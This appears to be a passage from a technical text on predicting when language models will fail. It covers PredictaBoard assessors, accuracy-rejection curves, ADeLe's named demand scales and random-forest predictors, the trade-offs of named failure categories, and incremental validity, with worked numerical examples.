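Participants had learned that the model does well on "questions related to sociology", and many apparently took this to include moral scenarios. As a result, they trusted the model where they had been right to doubt it. Teaching a list of strengths may therefore be riskier than teaching a list of weaknesses, since someone who applies a weakness too broadly only misses some help from the model. A membership rule with an explicit exclusion ("sociology, but not questions that ask whether an act is wrong") would probably have prevented some of these mistakes.

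### Predicting failures without categories

A program can learn to predict failures without a written description of them, and it won't misremember what it learned. An *assessor* is a model trained on a target model's past results to estimate the chance that it will answer a new question correctly. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for pairs of target models and assessors. The assessors are not allowed to use the target model's answer, so they can reject a question before anyone pays for an answer.

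The benchmark scores pairs because a predictable model can be safer than one that fails less often. For example, if a driving system always detects pedestrians in daylight but often misses them at night, a driver can take over after dark. With a system that fails less often but at random, the driver can't know when to take over.

An *accuracy-rejection curve* shows how the target model's accuracy on the remaining questions changes as the assessor rejects more questions. In the running example, the model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Suppose the assessor rejects the 300 questions it rates riskiest, which include 130 of the errors. The model then gets 70 of the other 700 wrong, an accuracy of 90%. If the assessor can't reach 90% accuracy by rejecting fewer questions, the *predictably valid region* at a 10% error tolerance is 70% of the questions.

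By comparison, rejecting the 50 leap-day questions leaves 170 errors in 950 questions and raises accuracy only from 80% to 82%. A category can predict errors among its own members very well and still do little for overall accuracy, because most errors lie outside it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 language models with assessors, which are classifiers that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. They built the assessors from four ways of turning text into numbers and three kinds of classifier, which gave 492 pairs. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro and tested them on another part. Most were close to random guessing (an AUC of 0.5) at distinguishing errors from correct answers, and only a few came near 0.7. The share of questions that the pairs could accept fell sharply when the required accuracy rose from 80% to 90%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard,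 which the assessors hadn't trained on, and different pairs performed best there.

These baselines were simple, and the benchmark is meant to encourage better ones, but they show that having thousands of past results doesn't make a model's errors easy to foresee. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite an online test in which people predicted GPT-4's success only marginally better than guessing.

### ADeLe: predicting from named demands

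ADeLe combines the two approaches by giving an assessor named features instead of unnamed ones. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (the top level).

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Abilities (11) | Attention, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one knows, understanding other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial reasoning |
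| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences, everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared elsewhere), volume (how long it takes a competent person) |

A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it is 75%.

A demand describes the question, independently of any model. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which also uses the scales, defines demands as what a fully competent solver must have to answer correctly. Each level on a scale therefore works as an input-defined category, with a written description and three example questions to determine which questions belong in it. GPT-4o used these to rate all the questions. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with levels that five people chose together (0.86 on average,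 where 1 is perfect).

Zhou and colleagues use the ratings to estimate each target model's *ability* on every scale, which is the demand level at which the model has a 50% chance of success. For each scale, they take only the questions where no other demand is higher and fit a curve to the model's accuracy at each level. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge. Adding many level-5 questions to a test would lower its accuracy but leave its ability about the same, because the curve treats each level separately. The calculation also needs only one model's results, whereas FailureScope's predictions depend on other models' results.

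Zhou and colleagues trained a *random forest* for each target model to predict its success. A random forest combines many decision trees, which here split the questions by their ratings. They compared this method with a random forest that used averaged word embeddings and with a language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, trained to predict success from the question's text. The table gives the average AUC over 15 target models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

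| Test questions | Named demands | Word embeddings | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the same tasks as the training data | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the named demands ranked questions by risk no better than the trained language model did, but they gave more accurate probabilities. The average gap between predicted and actual success rates was about 1 percentage point for the demands and 4 for the language model. The demands' advantage in ranking appeared on new tasks and grew on new benchmarks. The word embeddings failed completely on the new benchmarks, but they are an old technique and a weak baseline, so the demands' lead of 0.06 over the trained language model on those benchmarks is the better measure of what the demands add.

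These AUCs are much higher than PredictaBoard's, possibly in part because they pool questions from different benchmarks. Suppose a model gets 95 of 100 questions right on one benchmark and 30 of 100 on another. An assessor that recognizes only which benchmark a question came from would have an AUC of 0.85, even though it couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones within either benchmark. Recognizing the source helps less when the benchmark is new, which may be one reason all three methods did worse on new benchmarks.

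Predictions also worsened more on new benchmarks for reasoning models than for most others. For o1, the strongest model tested, AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models still succeeded fairly often at level 5. Today's models are much stronger than o1, so the scales would need harder questions and higher levels to predict their failures.

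### What a name adds, and what it costs

If an unnamed predictor ranks questions just as well, named categories need some other advantage to be worth using. The most obvious is that people can learn them, whereas nobody can memorize a random forest. Most of Stringham and colleagues' participants learned to apply a handful of descriptions within about an hour.

People can also dispute a category's name. When EvalTree named "ethical communication" as a weakness of GPT-4, the researchers could read the requests in that group and discover that voters were voting against the model for refusing toxic ones. A predictor without named categories might have forecast the lost votes equally well, but it would not have given people a stated weakness to question.

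Finally, naming a failure category can help people decide what to do about it. A payroll office that knows about the leap-day weakness can send those questions to a date calculator, and a developer can write training examples for them. If they knew only that the model had a 60% chance of failure, they could only be careful.

ADeLe's ratings can support this kind of diagnosis. If a question demands level 4 in logical reasoning and the model's ability is 2, the comparison predicts a failure and suggests a reason. But the random forest can use any combination of ratings, so it may have based its prediction on something else. The suggested reason is therefore a hypothesis to test, for example with an otherwise similar question that needs less logical reasoning.

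Using named categories also takes work, because someone has to write the rules and a person or a language model has to rate every new question before the predictor can use it. ADeLe's 18 scales required 289,944 ratings. Training a random forest on those ratings then took four seconds for each target model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the trained language model.

A broad category can also miss a narrow weakness. Two date questions that differ only in whether the year is a leap year would probably get identical ratings on all 18 scales. ADeLe would give both the same chance of success, even if the model regularly fails the leap-year version and answers the other correctly. ADeLe's date arithmetic questions did have uniformly low demands. A predictor that reads the question text, or an analyst who reads the errors, could in principle learn the difference.

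A narrow name has the opposite problem, because it misses most errors. Used alone as a predictor, the leap-day category flags 15% of the errors and 2.5% of the right answers. For a yes-or-no predictor, AUC is 0.5 plus half the difference between these shares. Here it is 0.56, barely better than guessing, even though the category's error rate is three times the average. A program would need dozens of such categories to match a good predictor that doesn't use named categories, but this one is enough for a person who often asks about dates.

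### Incremental validity

Some categories predict failures only because their members are hard for every model. A category's *incremental validity* is how much it improves predictions based on general difficulty alone. Psychologists use the term for how much a new test improves predictions based on existing tests.

Suppose an analyst calls a question hard if most other models get it wrong, and easy otherwise. The table shows two ways a model could make 30 errors on 50 leap-day questions.

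| | Leap-day questions wrong | Other questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, hard questions | 29 of 40 (73%) | 80 of 110 (73%) |
| Case A, easy questions | 1 of 10 (10%) | 90 of 840 (11%) |
| Case B, hard questions | 8 of 10 (80%) | 98 of 140 (70%) |
| Case B, easy questions | 22 of 40 (55%) | 72 of 810 (9%) |

In both cases, the category has an error rate of 60% and coverage of 15%. In case A, knowing that a question involves a leap day adds nothing once the analyst knows how hard the question is. Difficulty alone gives an AUC of 0.75, and adding the category doesn't change it. In case B, the model fails many leap-day questions that are easy for other models, and adding the category raises the AUC from 0.74 to 0.78. The overall gain is small because only 5% of the questions involve a leap day, but for those questions the difference between 9% and 55% is very large.

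A category without incremental validity can still be true and useful. The other models may find leap-day questions hard because they also skip 29 February, and then the category explains the difficulty. A program with a good difficulty estimate doesn't need the category, but a person without one still benefits from the warning.

An analyst can estimate a question's difficulty from other models' results only if those models have already answered it. For new questions, a person or language model can rate the difficulty directly. The supplement to the journal version of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2026) includes a rubric for generic difficulty, which serves as a baseline for the 18 scales. An analyst could train one predictor on that rating alone and another on the rating plus a category, then compare them on new inputs.

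ADeLe's scales overlap in what they predict. Zhou and colleagues found that six of them predicted success almost as well as the full set, so most of the others add little to the forecast. Those scales may still be worth keeping for diagnosis, because a developer would fix a gap in chemistry differently from a weakness in logic, even if low scores on both scales predict failure on the same questions.
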